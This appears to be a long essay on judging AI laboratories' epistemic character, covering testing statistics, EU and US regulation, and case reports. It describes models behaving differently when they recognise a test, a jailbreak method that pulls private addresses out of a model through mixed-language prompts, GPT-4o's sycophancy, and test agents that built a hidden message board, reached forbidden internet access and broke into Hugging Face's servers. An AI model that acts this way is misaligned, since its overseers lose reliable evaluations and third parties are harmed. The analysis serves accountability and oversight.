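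De Rooij prefers a functionalist account, on which a group has a virtue if its organization makes it work as a virtuous agent would. He and de Bruin apply the idea to companies in *Real Life Collective Epistemic Virtue and Vice* (2022). On their account, an epistemically virtuous company typically puts people in roles that suit their virtues, helps them act on those virtues, and has remedies for the vices that remain.

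De Bruin's earlier chapter on banks explains each part. A chief risk officer has to look for hidden risks and welcome disagreement, whereas a chief executive needs the courage to admit that subordinates often know more. But good people in the right posts achieve little without support. De Bruin describes firms that pay a consultant a lot for a safety report and then file it unread. Support need not be expensive. When Xerox wanted its engineers to share their solutions to printer problems, it found that they contributed more readily to a database that displayed their names.

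The best example of a remedy is a rotation scheme at an Argentinian branch of an American bank, which Andrew Hertzberg and two colleagues studied. Each loan officer helped borrowers to succeed and also reported whether they were likely to repay, so an officer who reported trouble made herself look bad. The bank therefore moved officers between clients at times they could not predict exactly. The chance of a move was below 5 per cent during the first 33 months and 58 per cent over the following three months. If an officer's successor reported the bad news, the loss to her reputation, measured by the loans she managed, could be four times as large as if she had reported it herself. The scheme thus gave officers a reason to report bad news even if they did not particularly value candour.

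A laboratory could similarly hand each evaluation to a different engineer at an unpredictable time and ask her to reopen a few of the queries her predecessor had closed. Cedar's engineers would then want to open the grading script before somebody else did.

The functionalist account fits large companies well, and an assessor can check much of it from staff records and the history of decisions. But it may lead a company to think that adopting the right procedures is enough to give it a good character. Fricker argues that procedures alone cannot have virtues or vices. If a child protection service has no way of passing on cases when a social worker falls ill, people may call the service negligent, but a procedure has no will and deserves no blame. Procedures depend on the people who carry them out. If Cedar adopted the rotation scheme, its staff might teach each newcomer to leave old queries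 closed. A functionalist should agree that Cedar would then be no better, since it would still not be handling anomalies as a careful agent would. De Rooij also accepts that commercial pressure can break a company's good habits, and suggests that it may be enough to ascribe traits that hold within the company's own line of work.

De Ridder leaves open what a group virtue ultimately is and asks how groups come to have one. He describes three routes, which he calls addition, interaction and emergence.

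Careful testers can add up to a careful team, but a group doesn't always share its members' traits. Open-minded people may together become credulous, and a bold person and a meticulous one may dampen each other's boldness and care. Cautious managers may also reject a creative team's good ideas.

Interaction here means that people do better or worse together than they would alone, or that the group's structure and culture change how they behave. Between 1938 and 1948 the Mathematical Tables Project employed up to 450 previously unemployed people to do the arithmetic for large tables of mathematical functions. Its mathematicians used six to eight procedures to check each calculation, so the tables did not depend on anyone being unusually careful. Culture can have a similar effect. De Ridder repeats Richard Dawkins's story of an elderly Oxford zoologist who had taught for years that the Golgi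 apparatus, a structure inside cells, was an illusion. After a visiting American presented convincing evidence that it was real, the zoologist shook his hand, thanked him, and said that he had been wrong for fifteen years, and the audience applauded enthusiastically. People who hear such a story often enough will probably find it easier to admit their own mistakes.

Emergence would give a group qualities that no individual could have, or could have to the same degree. For example, a group can govern its own members and contain more varied experience than one person could collect in a lifetime. De Ridder calls emergence the most speculative of his three models. Cedar's carelessness seems to come from interaction, since its engineers are careful when they work elsewhere.

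### Four vices, and some that the list omits

Baird and Calvard describe four epistemic vices they think are common in organizations: malevolence, insouciance, hubris and injustice. They say the list is incomplete and the vices may overlap, and they think a company can have one even if nobody who works there does.

Malevolence, the wilful opposition to knowledge, can be an organization's whole purpose. Soviet agents ran a campaign to convince the world that the United States had invented HIV. Insouciance, or indifference to the truth, can also become a policy. Baird and Calvard cite Naomi Klein's example of an advertising agency director who advised the marketing team never to visit the factories that made the products, because the truth would make the adverts harder to write.

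Hubris is an inflated sense of one's standing as a knower. Some hubristic people are convinced they have an authority they lack, like a property tycoon who thinks he can govern a country without learning anything about politics. Others are convinced they don't need to know, like executives who laugh at whatever the social responsibility department sends them. Hubris requires a conviction of superiority as well as a mistaken judgment. A laboratory would show hubris if its managers threw away outside testers' reports because they assumed no outsider could know the model better than they did.

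Epistemic injustice wrongs someone as a knower. In the testimonial kind, people believe someone less because of who she is. Fricker's example is the London police investigation into the 1993 murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager stabbed by a gang of white youths. According to the official report, officers did not properly follow up what his friend Duwayne Brooks told them, although he knew where the attackers had last been seen. In the other kind, which Baird and Calvard call hermeneutic, someone lacks the shared concepts to make sense of her own experience or explain it to others. Laboratories could commit both kinds. A contractor who rates a model's answers might report an anomaly that her managers ignore until an engineer reports it too. Or she might notice that the model becomes oddly agreeable when she sounds upset, and find that the reporting form has no category for it.

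Meyer objects that a list like this starts from what philosophers have written about individuals. Companies have hierarchies and divide their labour, and both can obstruct knowledge in ways that no vice of a single person resembles. Employees may not speak up, or may not know which colleague has the information they need. (Meyer's alternative is to derive a list from the words that employees use about their own companies.)

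Suppose one team at a laboratory tests a model's web browsing and another tests its memory. Both do excellent work, but the model misbehaves only when it remembers something it read on a website the day before, and neither team's job includes testing for that. The laboratory will probably miss this fault, and similar ones in its next few models, even though nobody there is malevolent, indifferent or hubristic and nobody has disbelieved anyone.

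Some problems of hierarchy fit the list, since a manager who won't listen to his juniors may well be guilty of hubris or injustice, but the gap between the two teams does not. Meyer would still count it as a vice, because a company's systems for finding and storing information resemble an individual's perception and memory, and a system that undermines knowledge is a defect of the company. Fricker would say that a structure by itself deserves no blame. Meyer is right if a vice need only obstruct knowledge. If it must also deserve criticism, as Cassam holds, the gap is a vice only when the laboratory has had a fair chance to notice it and has not closed it.

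### A stubborn tester

Some philosophers have argued that the vices of individuals can help a group find things out. Paul Smart calls this "Mandevillian intelligence", after Bernard Mandeville, who argued in the eighteenth century that private vices can bring public benefits, and Mandi Astola has defended a related idea about virtue. As de Ridder explains Smart's argument, many groups have to search among possible answers, and they need to explore widely before they settle on one. People who trust each other and share information quickly tend to settle too early on an answer that is good but not the best. Dogmatic people, or people who don't much trust their colleagues, keep looking elsewhere.

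Suppose that six testers are trying to make a model reveal private data. On Monday one of them gets a street address by asking the model to play a character. By Tuesday five of them are writing role-plays, and they collect sixty slightly different examples of the same fault. The sixth tester suspects that the model is more likely to reveal private data when people mix languages. Thirty attempts to exploit this have failed and her colleagues are tired of hearing about it, but on Thursday she finds a mixture of Welsh and Portuguese that extracts an address almost every time.

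De Ridder notes doubts about how robust some of the related modelling is, which is a reason not to hire many dogmatists. It also matters what job a stubborn person has. *How should we live our intellectual lives* argues that debates between opposing sides benefit from closed-minded advocates only if open-minded people act as judges or moderators. The tester's stubbornness would do great harm if she decided when the model was ready for release. De Bruin similarly suggests that confidence that would be excessive in a chief risk officer may suit a chief executive, though the evidence he reviews is mixed. Overconfident chief executives seem to be better innovators, but their mergers and acquisitions more often turn out badly.

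A group may also benefit from its members' vices by luck. Fricker imagines a debating society whose members are all prejudiced, but in opposite directions, so their debates come out neutral. She denies that the society is fair-minded, because nobody in it is responding to the demands of fairness. A laboratory that happens to employ one stubborn believer and one stubborn sceptic is in the same position, and may lose its balance when either resigns. It deserves more credit for this balance if its managers know why they employ both and give the final decision to somebody else.

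### When to call an organization vicious

Cassam's definition says what a vice is, but an outsider who accuses a company of having one also needs evidence that rules out bad luck, honest error and a single bad night. Five conditions, taken together, would do most of this work:

1. The company's staff had evidence at the time that something might be wrong.
2. They could have made a cheap further check.
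3. Someone decided to go ahead, or to close the matter, without making it.
4. The same thing happened again after someone had pointed out the problem.
5. A missing rule or a shortage of staff does not explain the conduct better.

The first condition guards against hindsight, since an assessor who knows the outcome can find a warning almost anywhere. The condition is harder to apply to a company than to a person, because a night-shift engineer may know something that the release manager doesn't. It seems fair to count any information that reached someone whose job was to act on it or pass it on. If such information regularly fails to reach senior staff, the company has a different fault in how it shares knowledge.

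A company that never tests long conversations, however, will have no strange transcripts to ignore, so it would pass by default. To prevent this, the assessor should also count outside evidence, such as users' complaints and other laboratories' published results.

The time a check takes matters because no developer can investigate everything. If the staff at Cedar needed twenty minutes to read a transcript and the grading script, all forty queries would have taken a little over thirteen hours, spread over five releases. If each query had required a month of new experiments, closing some of them might have been sensible. The assessor should also find out what was decided, who decided it and what reason they gave, because forty queries recorded as "grader error" are much stronger evidence than forty that nobody had got round to.

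A single lapse is fairly weak evidence of an organization's character, and its weight depends heavily on how the assessor learned of it. Suppose a careful laboratory dismisses one anomaly in twenty without investigating, a careless one dismisses half, and one laboratory in ten is careless. If an inspector picks an anomaly at random from a laboratory's records and finds that the staff dismissed it, the chance that the laboratory is careless rises from 10 to about 53 per cent. If she picks three and the staff dismissed them all, it rises to about 99 per cent, provided the three don't come from the same engineer on the same night. But if she reads in a newspaper that a laboratory with fifty anomalies dismissed at least one, the chance rises only to about 11 per cent, because a careful laboratory would do that about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

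Recurrence after correction provides evidence that a high count alone doesn't. Forty dismissals are consistent with a sincere trust in "grader error", but that trust would not excuse Cedar's staff if they kept dismissing queries after someone had shown them that half of the failures were real. Nobody has yet corrected Cedar, so a cautious outsider should wait to see how it responds to correction.

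The fifth condition would clear Birch, whose engineer was fourteen hours into her shift when she dismissed the lethal dose. A second engineer, or a rule that nobody closes a query alone, might well have prevented the mistake. A functionalist may object that a company without such a rule lacks a remedy against vice, and that this lack is part of what makes it vicious. An assessor can reconcile the two ideas by looking at what Birch does next. If it hires a second engineer, the shortage of staff was the better explanation. If it pays for a lavish launch and leaves one exhausted engineer on the night shift for the next three releases, Birch has chosen to be short of staff.

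Even a well-supported accusation may achieve little. Ian James Kidd uses the term "vice charging" for openly criticising others for their epistemic vices. Baird and Calvard report his warning that it is difficult to assign responsibility for such failings and to convince the accused or anyone else, and that several people may have to divide the work. For example, a former employee may know how Cedar treated its queries, while a statistician can say whether forty is a lot and a regulator can demand the records. The wording probably matters too. Cedar's managers can dismiss the word "reckless", but they would have to answer someone who said that their staff had closed forty queries unread, and eleven more since their own audit in March.

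## The argument that testing rules miss some failures of inquiry

A regulator who learned about Cedar's unread queries might not need to judge Cedar's character. She could ask whether Cedar had broken a rule and, if it hadn't, recommend a stricter one. Anyone who wants regulators to judge how a developer habitually investigates therefore has to show that even well-written testing rules would miss something.

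### What the law requires

The EU has the most detailed rules. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and assess and reduce "systemic risks". These are risks specific to the most capable models that could cause widespread harm, for example to public health or safety. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

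Article 55 doesn't specify what to test for or how many tests are enough. Much of that detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may choose to sign. Those who sign can rely on the Code to show they comply with Article 55, at least until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. Those who don't must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

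Signatories must always examine four risks: that a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that it could help them carry out large cyberattacks, that it could manipulate the public or important decision-makers, and that humans could lose control of it. They must also use a structured process to look for other risks, in which they consider near misses with similar models, among other things.

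The Code is fairly demanding about evaluations. Teams need expertise in the risk they are testing for and enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum in most cases. Qualified outsiders must usually run evaluations too, though a company may go without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable. Teams must guard against under-elicitation, which means not trying hard enough to get a model to show what it can do, and against sandbagging, which means a model doing badly on purpose. They must also include "open-ended testing", with the aim of finding behaviour that nobody expected. (A separate measure concerns a company's risk culture.)

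American states leave more to the developers. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not specify which tests to run or what sample sizes to use. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

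New York and Illinois have followed California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amendments bring the act into line with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework until January 2028. From then on, they must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws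 amount in practice to a national standard.

The American laws mostly require a developer to keep its own promises. Suppose Cedar promised in its framework to run 5,000 long conversations before each release but did not say what its engineers would do about unexpected results. Cedar could close all forty queries unread and still comply with its framework, so an auditor who checked only for compliance would have nothing to report.

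### The argument in steps

The case for going beyond testing rules runs roughly as follows.

1. Whoever writes a testing rule has to name in advance what a developer must test for, and can name only hazards that somebody has already thought of.
2. The rule, or the plan that a developer writes to comply with it, fixes a finite amount of testing. A pass shows that failures are probably rarer than a certain rate, not that there are none.
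3. A developer can complete the required tests and documents for show, without wanting to learn anything from them.
4. Even a developer who does want to learn has to make decisions that the rule doesn't settle. These include which question outside the list to ask next, what to make of an anomaly, and when to distrust a good score.
5. Two developers can therefore comply equally well and find out very different things about their models.
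6. The same kinds of decision come up with every new model, and a developer's usual way of making them is a lasting quality that helps it find things out or gets in the way.
7. So a standard about that quality can identify some failures of inquiry that the testing rule misses.

California's law illustrates the problem with lists. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one of a few named ways. If a model helped 10,000 thieves steal $2,000 each, the $20 million of damage would fall outside the definition because it came from 10,000 separate incidents. From 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers.

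Steps 4 and 6 are the most important. Judging a developer's habits is necessary only if no better rule could settle the decisions in step 4, and it is possible only if those decisions don't vary with who is on duty.

### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose a rule requires developers to run 3,000 independent test conversations in which a user asks for help breaking into someone else's bank account. A developer may release its model only if the model never helps. Two companies, Elm and Fir, run the test, and both models pass.

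If a model fails in a fraction *p* of such conversations, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001. Any higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95 per cent of tests of this size, so the companies can rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. They can't rule out a rate just under one in a thousand, at which a model would help about 10,000 thieves in 10 million such conversations.

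The 10,000 figure is a ceiling, and the true number might be zero. Each company would need about 3 million clean tests to lower the ceiling to ten thieves in 10 million conversations. The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. If Elm's staff wrote 300 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and the model treats all ten versions alike, Elm effectively has 300 tests and a ceiling of about 100,000 thieves.

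Elm announces that its model does not help with bank fraud. Fir reports that its model helps in fewer than one such conversation in a thousand, and arranges for staff to watch for account theft after release. Elm's conclusion is wrong, but this mistake only weakly supports character-based standards, because a better rule could correct it. Legislators could require every developer to publish its test score with an upper bound on how often the model helps, and any competent statistician could check that bound.

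The transcripts are harder to write a rule about. In 212 of the 3,000 conversations, both models said the request looked like a test before refusing it. Elm's engineers noticed this but moved on, because a refusal counts as a pass. Someone at Fir wondered whether the model would have refused if it had thought the thief was real. She rewrote the 212 requests with spelling mistakes, names of real banks and plausible hard-luck stories, and the model helped with nine. Fir now knows that its ceiling of one in a thousand was unreliable, because the calculation assumed that the model treats a test like a real conversation.

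The rule didn't require Fir's engineer to read transcripts that had passed, or to find that remark interesting. After the news got out, legislators could require developers to rewrite any test that a model recognises. But the next anomaly would probably be different, such as a model that refuses in its reply but puts the instructions in an attached spreadsheet. Fir also can't investigate every oddity, and most will turn out to be dull, so part of what makes its engineer good at her job is that she picked this one.

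### Rules that require open-ended testing

Defenders of rules can answer that the rule in this example is a poor one and that the European Code is already much better. Elm would find it hard to defend itself under the Code, because signatories must use up-to-date techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. They must also fund staff to look for software bugs and refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is, since these can make the results of a test for dangerous abilities falsely reassuring. The Code also requires open-ended testing, so it is more than a list of known hazards, and the first step of the argument is too simple.

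A rule can therefore oblige a developer to look for the unexpected, but it is much less clear how an official could tell whether the developer has really looked. A framework document based on the Code and hosted by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has one bullet point on open-ended testing, and a general document could probably add little more. Elm could assign two qualified people to the task for 20 business days, and they could enter variations on last year's prompts, log each one, and file a forty-page report saying they found nothing unexpected.

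Elm would send its report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If 212 of 3,000 transcripts contain the remark about testing, the chance that five samples include at least one of them is about 31 per cent. If only one transcript is strange, the chance is one in 600. Elm must also send any transcript that matters to understanding a risk, but engineers who thought the remark unimportant would leave those transcripts out. The Office may ask for more samples, but it has to know there is a reason to ask.

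An expert could still read the log of Elm's open-ended testing and conclude that the work was poor, without needing a view of Elm's character. This seems right, and it may be enough for a single release. But officials can't read everything, and they have to decide which companies' next reports to trust and which to examine closely. For that they need to know how each company usually responds to surprising results, which is what a character-based standard is about.

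### The reasonable developer

Lawyers can reply that they already have a standard for judgment. In negligence cases, a court asks whether somebody took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the circumstances, even if no legislator foresaw them. A court could find, without calling Elm incurious, that a reasonable developer would have looked into 212 remarks about testing.

California's law contains only fragments of such a standard. In its findings, the legislature declared that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but this states an intention and imposes no duty. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the 3,000 tests had concerned biological weapons and Elm had wrongly announced that its model never helped with them.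 A court deciding whether the exception applied would have to examine Elm's grounds for the claim, and so how well it had investigated. But the question would arise only because Elm had made an announcement, so a developer that investigates just as badly and words its statements carefully faces little risk under this provision.

Even a full duty of reasonable care would differ from a character-based standard in two ways. Courts usually apply it after an injury, such as the theft of money from people's bank accounts. It also concerns particular acts rather than habits. Birch and Cedar each dismissed a transcript in which a model confirmed a lethal dose. A court hearing a claim from a patient's family might well treat them alike, since the family's loss is the same. But a regulator who can inspect only one of them next year would want to know that Cedar does this habitually.

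The two standards overlap, since Montmarquet's conscientious inquirer is close to a reasonable person who does research. Because the industry is young, judges have little established practice to compare a developer with, and the practice that exists may be bad. They would need a description of good inquiry into a model, and the literature on intellectual virtue could help provide one even if no statute mentioned character.

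### Vagueness and favouritism

A developer can check whether it has run 3,000 tests more easily than whether it has been humble enough, and legislators have reason to worry about this. When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, she complained that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and she had already reached an agreement with the legislature to clarify it. If that bill was too vague for her, she would not have accepted a duty to be intellectually humble.

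Vague standards also make favouritism easier. An inspector who once worked at Fir may see its unread transcripts as honest oversights and Elm's as indifference. Elm would struggle to contest that verdict. A company accused of skipping a test can produce the log, but it has no similar way to prove that it isn't arrogant, and an angry denial may look like more evidence that it is.

An inspector who is usually right could still accuse mostly innocent developers. Suppose one developer in ten habitually investigates badly, and she judges each developer correctly 80 per cent of the time. Out of 100 developers, she would accuse eight of the ten bad ones and 18 of the 90 good ones, so about 69 per cent of those she accused would be innocent.

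Defenders of character-based standards can partly answer these objections. Existing rules are vague too, since the Code repeatedly leaves officials to decide what is "appropriate", "adequate" or "state-of-the-art". A character-based standard can also describe conduct in plain terms, such as a duty to explain unexpected results before dismissing them. Elm could then contest a finding by showing what it did about its last thirty unexpected results. And if an adverse finding led to closer inspection instead of a fine, the 18 innocent developers would lose some time but be cleared, and the inspector would still catch eight of the ten bad ones.

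The number of developers matters as well. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the group that drafted the Code's safety chapter said they assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to comply with the duties on systemic risk. Officials could get to know 15 companies well enough to judge how each of them works, but not 5,000. However, the same few inspectors and engineers would meet year after year and sometimes hire one another, so favouritism would be a bigger danger. Written reasons and a second inspector who has never met the company would reduce this danger but could not remove it entirely.

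### Blame for not knowing

Calling Elm lazy or arrogant usually means blaming it, but Elm has an obvious excuse, because its engineers didn't know that their model would help thieves. Whether they are to blame for the thefts seems to depend on whether they are to blame for their ignorance, and philosophers disagree about what makes someone blameworthy for ignorance.

Gideon Rosen argues in "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003) that we can blame someone for a wrong she does out of ignorance only if she is to blame for being ignorant. She is to blame for that only if her ignorance came from an earlier failure, such as not checking something, for which she is also to blame. But she may not have checked because she didn't realise that she had to, and then the same question arises about that piece of ignorance. So she is to blame only if, at some point, she did something that she knew was wrong.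 Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that this happened, so we should rarely be confident in blaming people who act from ignorance.

An engineer at Elm saw the remarks about testing and left the 212 passes as they were. She thought the remarks didn't matter, because she learned the job at Elm, where nobody looks into a test that a model has passed. Rosen would probably not blame her unless at some point she thought "I ought to look into this" and then didn't bother. The same may be true of each of her colleagues.

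William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that vices can make ignorance blameworthy too. On his account, a person is to blame for her ignorance if she failed to avoid or correct it because of a vice such as arrogance, laziness or dogmatism, and we could reasonably have expected better given her abilities and opportunities. This is true even if she never knowingly did wrong. The engineer had the transcripts on her screen and a free afternoon, and she knew that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. If she didn't look because she was too pleased with her own test to doubt it, FitzPatrick would say that she is to blame.

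Rosen's supporters can ask where an engineer's arrogance came from. She didn't decide to become arrogant, and if she has never seen herself that way, it seems unfair to expect her to do anything about it. FitzPatrick's supporters can answer that arrogant people seldom see themselves as arrogant, so Rosen's view excuses people more readily the more arrogant they are. On that view, an engineer who cuts corners while worrying that she is doing so is to blame, but one who cuts them without ever doubting herself is not. The underlying disagreement is about whether it is fair to expect people to act on reasons they could see but don't.

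An assessor who only wants to know whether to trust Elm's next report can avoid this dispute, since on Cassam's account we can criticise a vice without blaming anyone for it. Courts avoid it too. The Blog of the APA's *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* describes how Air Canada was held liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, although the airline had denied liability. But having to pay compensation is not the same as deserving blame, and someone who wants to dismiss the engineer or disgrace the company can't avoid the dispute.

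The same article describes the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious and opaque ignorance. We are consciously ignorant of things that we know we don't know, and opaquely ignorant of things that we haven't yet imagined. If Elm had written in its own records, "We have not checked whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test," it would have been consciously ignorant. If its managers had then agreed that they ought to check and released the model anyway, they would have come close to the knowing wrong that Rosen requires.

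Testing rules can therefore help critics who accept even the strict view. Under the Code, a developer must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use a model. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable would no longer hold. Once a developer has written down what it doesn't know, it can no longer plead that the gap never occurred to it. (A cynical developer will write as little as it can.)

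People in a company may each know only part of the truth. At Elm, the engineer who wrote the tests might have known that they looked artificial, the one who read the transcripts might have known that the model had noticed, and the release manager might have known only that the score was perfect. None of them would have known enough to do wrong deliberately. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), which draws on studies that asked AI developers about their moral responsibilities, argues that developers see themselves as responsible for more than their role. It also argues that they lack a community that could scrutinize the ethics of their choices, and that their workplaces often make it harder for them to act on their principles. If that is right, it may be fairer to criticize Elm's habits as a company than to look for a guilty engineer.

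### Virtues and vices in AI ethics

Thilo Hagendorff has made a similar argument about ethics codes. Many companies and governments have published principles for AI, such as fairness, transparency and safety. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) objects that breaking these principles has few or no consequences, and he cites research that found the principles had no significant influence on technology developers' decisions. He thinks people in the field need certain character traits before principles can do any good.

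He took the principles that recur in surveys of AI ethics guidelines and asked what sort of person would act on each one without a rule. An honest person, for instance, tends to be open about mistakes and doesn't hide technical shortcomings, which covers much of what guidelines call transparency. He ended up with four basic virtues: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. He added prudence and fortitude, which protect the other four. Prudence includes recognising one's own biases. Someone with fortitude might insist on a trial run when her managers want to rush a risky product to market.

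Hagendorff's virtues are mostly moral, and moral virtues don't guarantee good inquiry. Elm's engineer might be honest and fair, and care deeply about fraud victims, without seeing why 212 remarks about testing matter. Prudence comes closest to what she lacks, since it overlaps with intellectual humility. His evidence is also about principles that carry no penalties, so it doesn't show that enforceable testing rules would fail.

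He doubts that penalties would do much better, though, at least inside organisations. He argues that people who work under rewards and punishments attend to the conduct these cover and neglect the rest, and that a fine can turn a moral question into a question of cost. The fines in California's law give some support to this worry. A penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of even the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, and a company might decide that delaying a release would cost it more.

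Hagendorff also relies on experiments in which circumstances as trivial as the noise of a lawnmower affected whether people helped a stranger. He presents fortitude as the remedy for such pressures, but if circumstances influence people that easily, it isn't obvious why fortitude would withstand them. He does recommend changes to organisations as well as to individuals, and he warns that people may rebel against an ethics programme that seems to restrict their freedom. A regulator might do better to ask developers for records of how they dealt with anomalies than to require their engineers to be humble.

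All six of Hagendorff's traits are virtues. Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026), in *The dark side of technomoral life*, argue that writers on AI ethics focus too much on virtue, flourishing and progress and neglect failings. They call for a vice framework for AI, which would give more room to negative concepts such as epistemic vice and corruption. Their examples come from universities and everyday life, so someone still has to work out how the framework would apply to companies that build AI models.

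Looking for epistemic vices may be a good way to assess AI developers. Laws usually forbid the worst conduct and leave excellence to choice, and vices are also easier to demonstrate than virtues. An assessor mostly needs a developer's records of past anomalies to show that it has a habit that keeps it ignorant, whereas to show that it is intellectually humble, she would have to rule out luck and, on some accounts, discover its motives.

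The idea that a technology can corrupt its users, making them worse, also seems relevant to developers who let one AI model mark the tests of another. Suppose an automated grader marks 99 per cent of transcripts correctly. A new engineer carefully rereads twenty transcripts a day and finds a mistake about once a week, usually a trivial one. By the spring she is rereading five a day, and by the summer she reads only the scores. She never decided to stop caring whether the grader is right, and her company has always complied with a rule requiring graders to be 99 per cent accurate.

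## Case reports from AI laboratories, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both disclosed things they failed to notice about their own models. These accounts are valuable because companies seldom tell outsiders which warnings their staff saw and what they decided to do about them. But each company was writing about itself and chose what to leave out.

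That makes the five conditions for calling an organization vicious harder to apply here than they were to Cedar, whose records were complete enough for the argument. The conditions are that the evidence was available at the time, that an easy check existed, that the organization decided to skip it, that it did so again after a warning, and that no other explanation fits better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

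On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update got past the company's checks.

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before a launch. Automated tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do, but also the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of ordinary users tried the new version, and the company looked at their ratings, preferences and habits.

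The automated tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they mostly complained about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. No release test measured sycophancy either. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

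OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update on its testers' impressions alone. It launched because the trial users had liked the model, and later described this as "the wrong call". By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The trial users' enthusiasm was weaker evidence than it looked. The update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The user trial also measured approval, and a model that has learned to please people will do well in it whether it helps them or flatters them.

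Suppose, using invented figures, that good updates and flattering ones each pass the trial 90 per cent of the time. Passing is then no evidence that an update is good. Suppose also that expert testers feel uneasy about half of flattering updates and a tenth of good ones. If OpenAI initially put the chance of flattery at 10 per cent, the testers' unease should have raised it to about 36 per cent. If users enjoy flattery about as much as help, OpenAI overruled the better evidence.

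The first three conditions seem to hold. Staff had some evidence, though the testers' phrase "slightly off" is vague. They could probably have checked further with little effort by asking the uneasy testers what bothered them, or by running a simple test for flattery on both versions. OpenAI has also said publicly that it weighed the testers' doubts and went ahead. The fourth condition does not hold, at least on OpenAI's account, which includes no earlier warning about the same mistake. The company also reversed its decision within days.

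The best rival explanation is that OpenAI had no rule making a model's personality a reason to block a launch. People who have good numbers and a vague complaint will usually trust the numbers. This explains the staff's conduct but is a weaker excuse for the company, which writes its own process. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had identified the hazard but had not written a release test for it. A legislator could have required that test, so the case supports character-based standards less than it might seem to. The launch looks like a mistake in Birch's sense, a bad inquiry by people who may usually do better.

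OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the user trial looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions.

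This last promise is close to a character-based standard, because keeping it requires someone to weigh impressions that can't be measured. The company could comply in name only by writing "we considered the testers' concerns" in every launch file. But the promise also makes the next case easier to judge, because if OpenAI again overrules uneasy staff when its other results look good, it can no longer say that nobody had pointed out the problem.

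### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do, and it meant to keep the agents in a sealed test area. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

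OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the dates.

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. | Testing continued. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found the message board. | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. |
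| 5 July | After an outage, responders found signs of a serious break-in to an internal service. | They took the service offline and tightened access. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July. |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI knew of the attack. | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. |
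| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders back to the same evaluation. | They stopped it, and on 20 July found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. |

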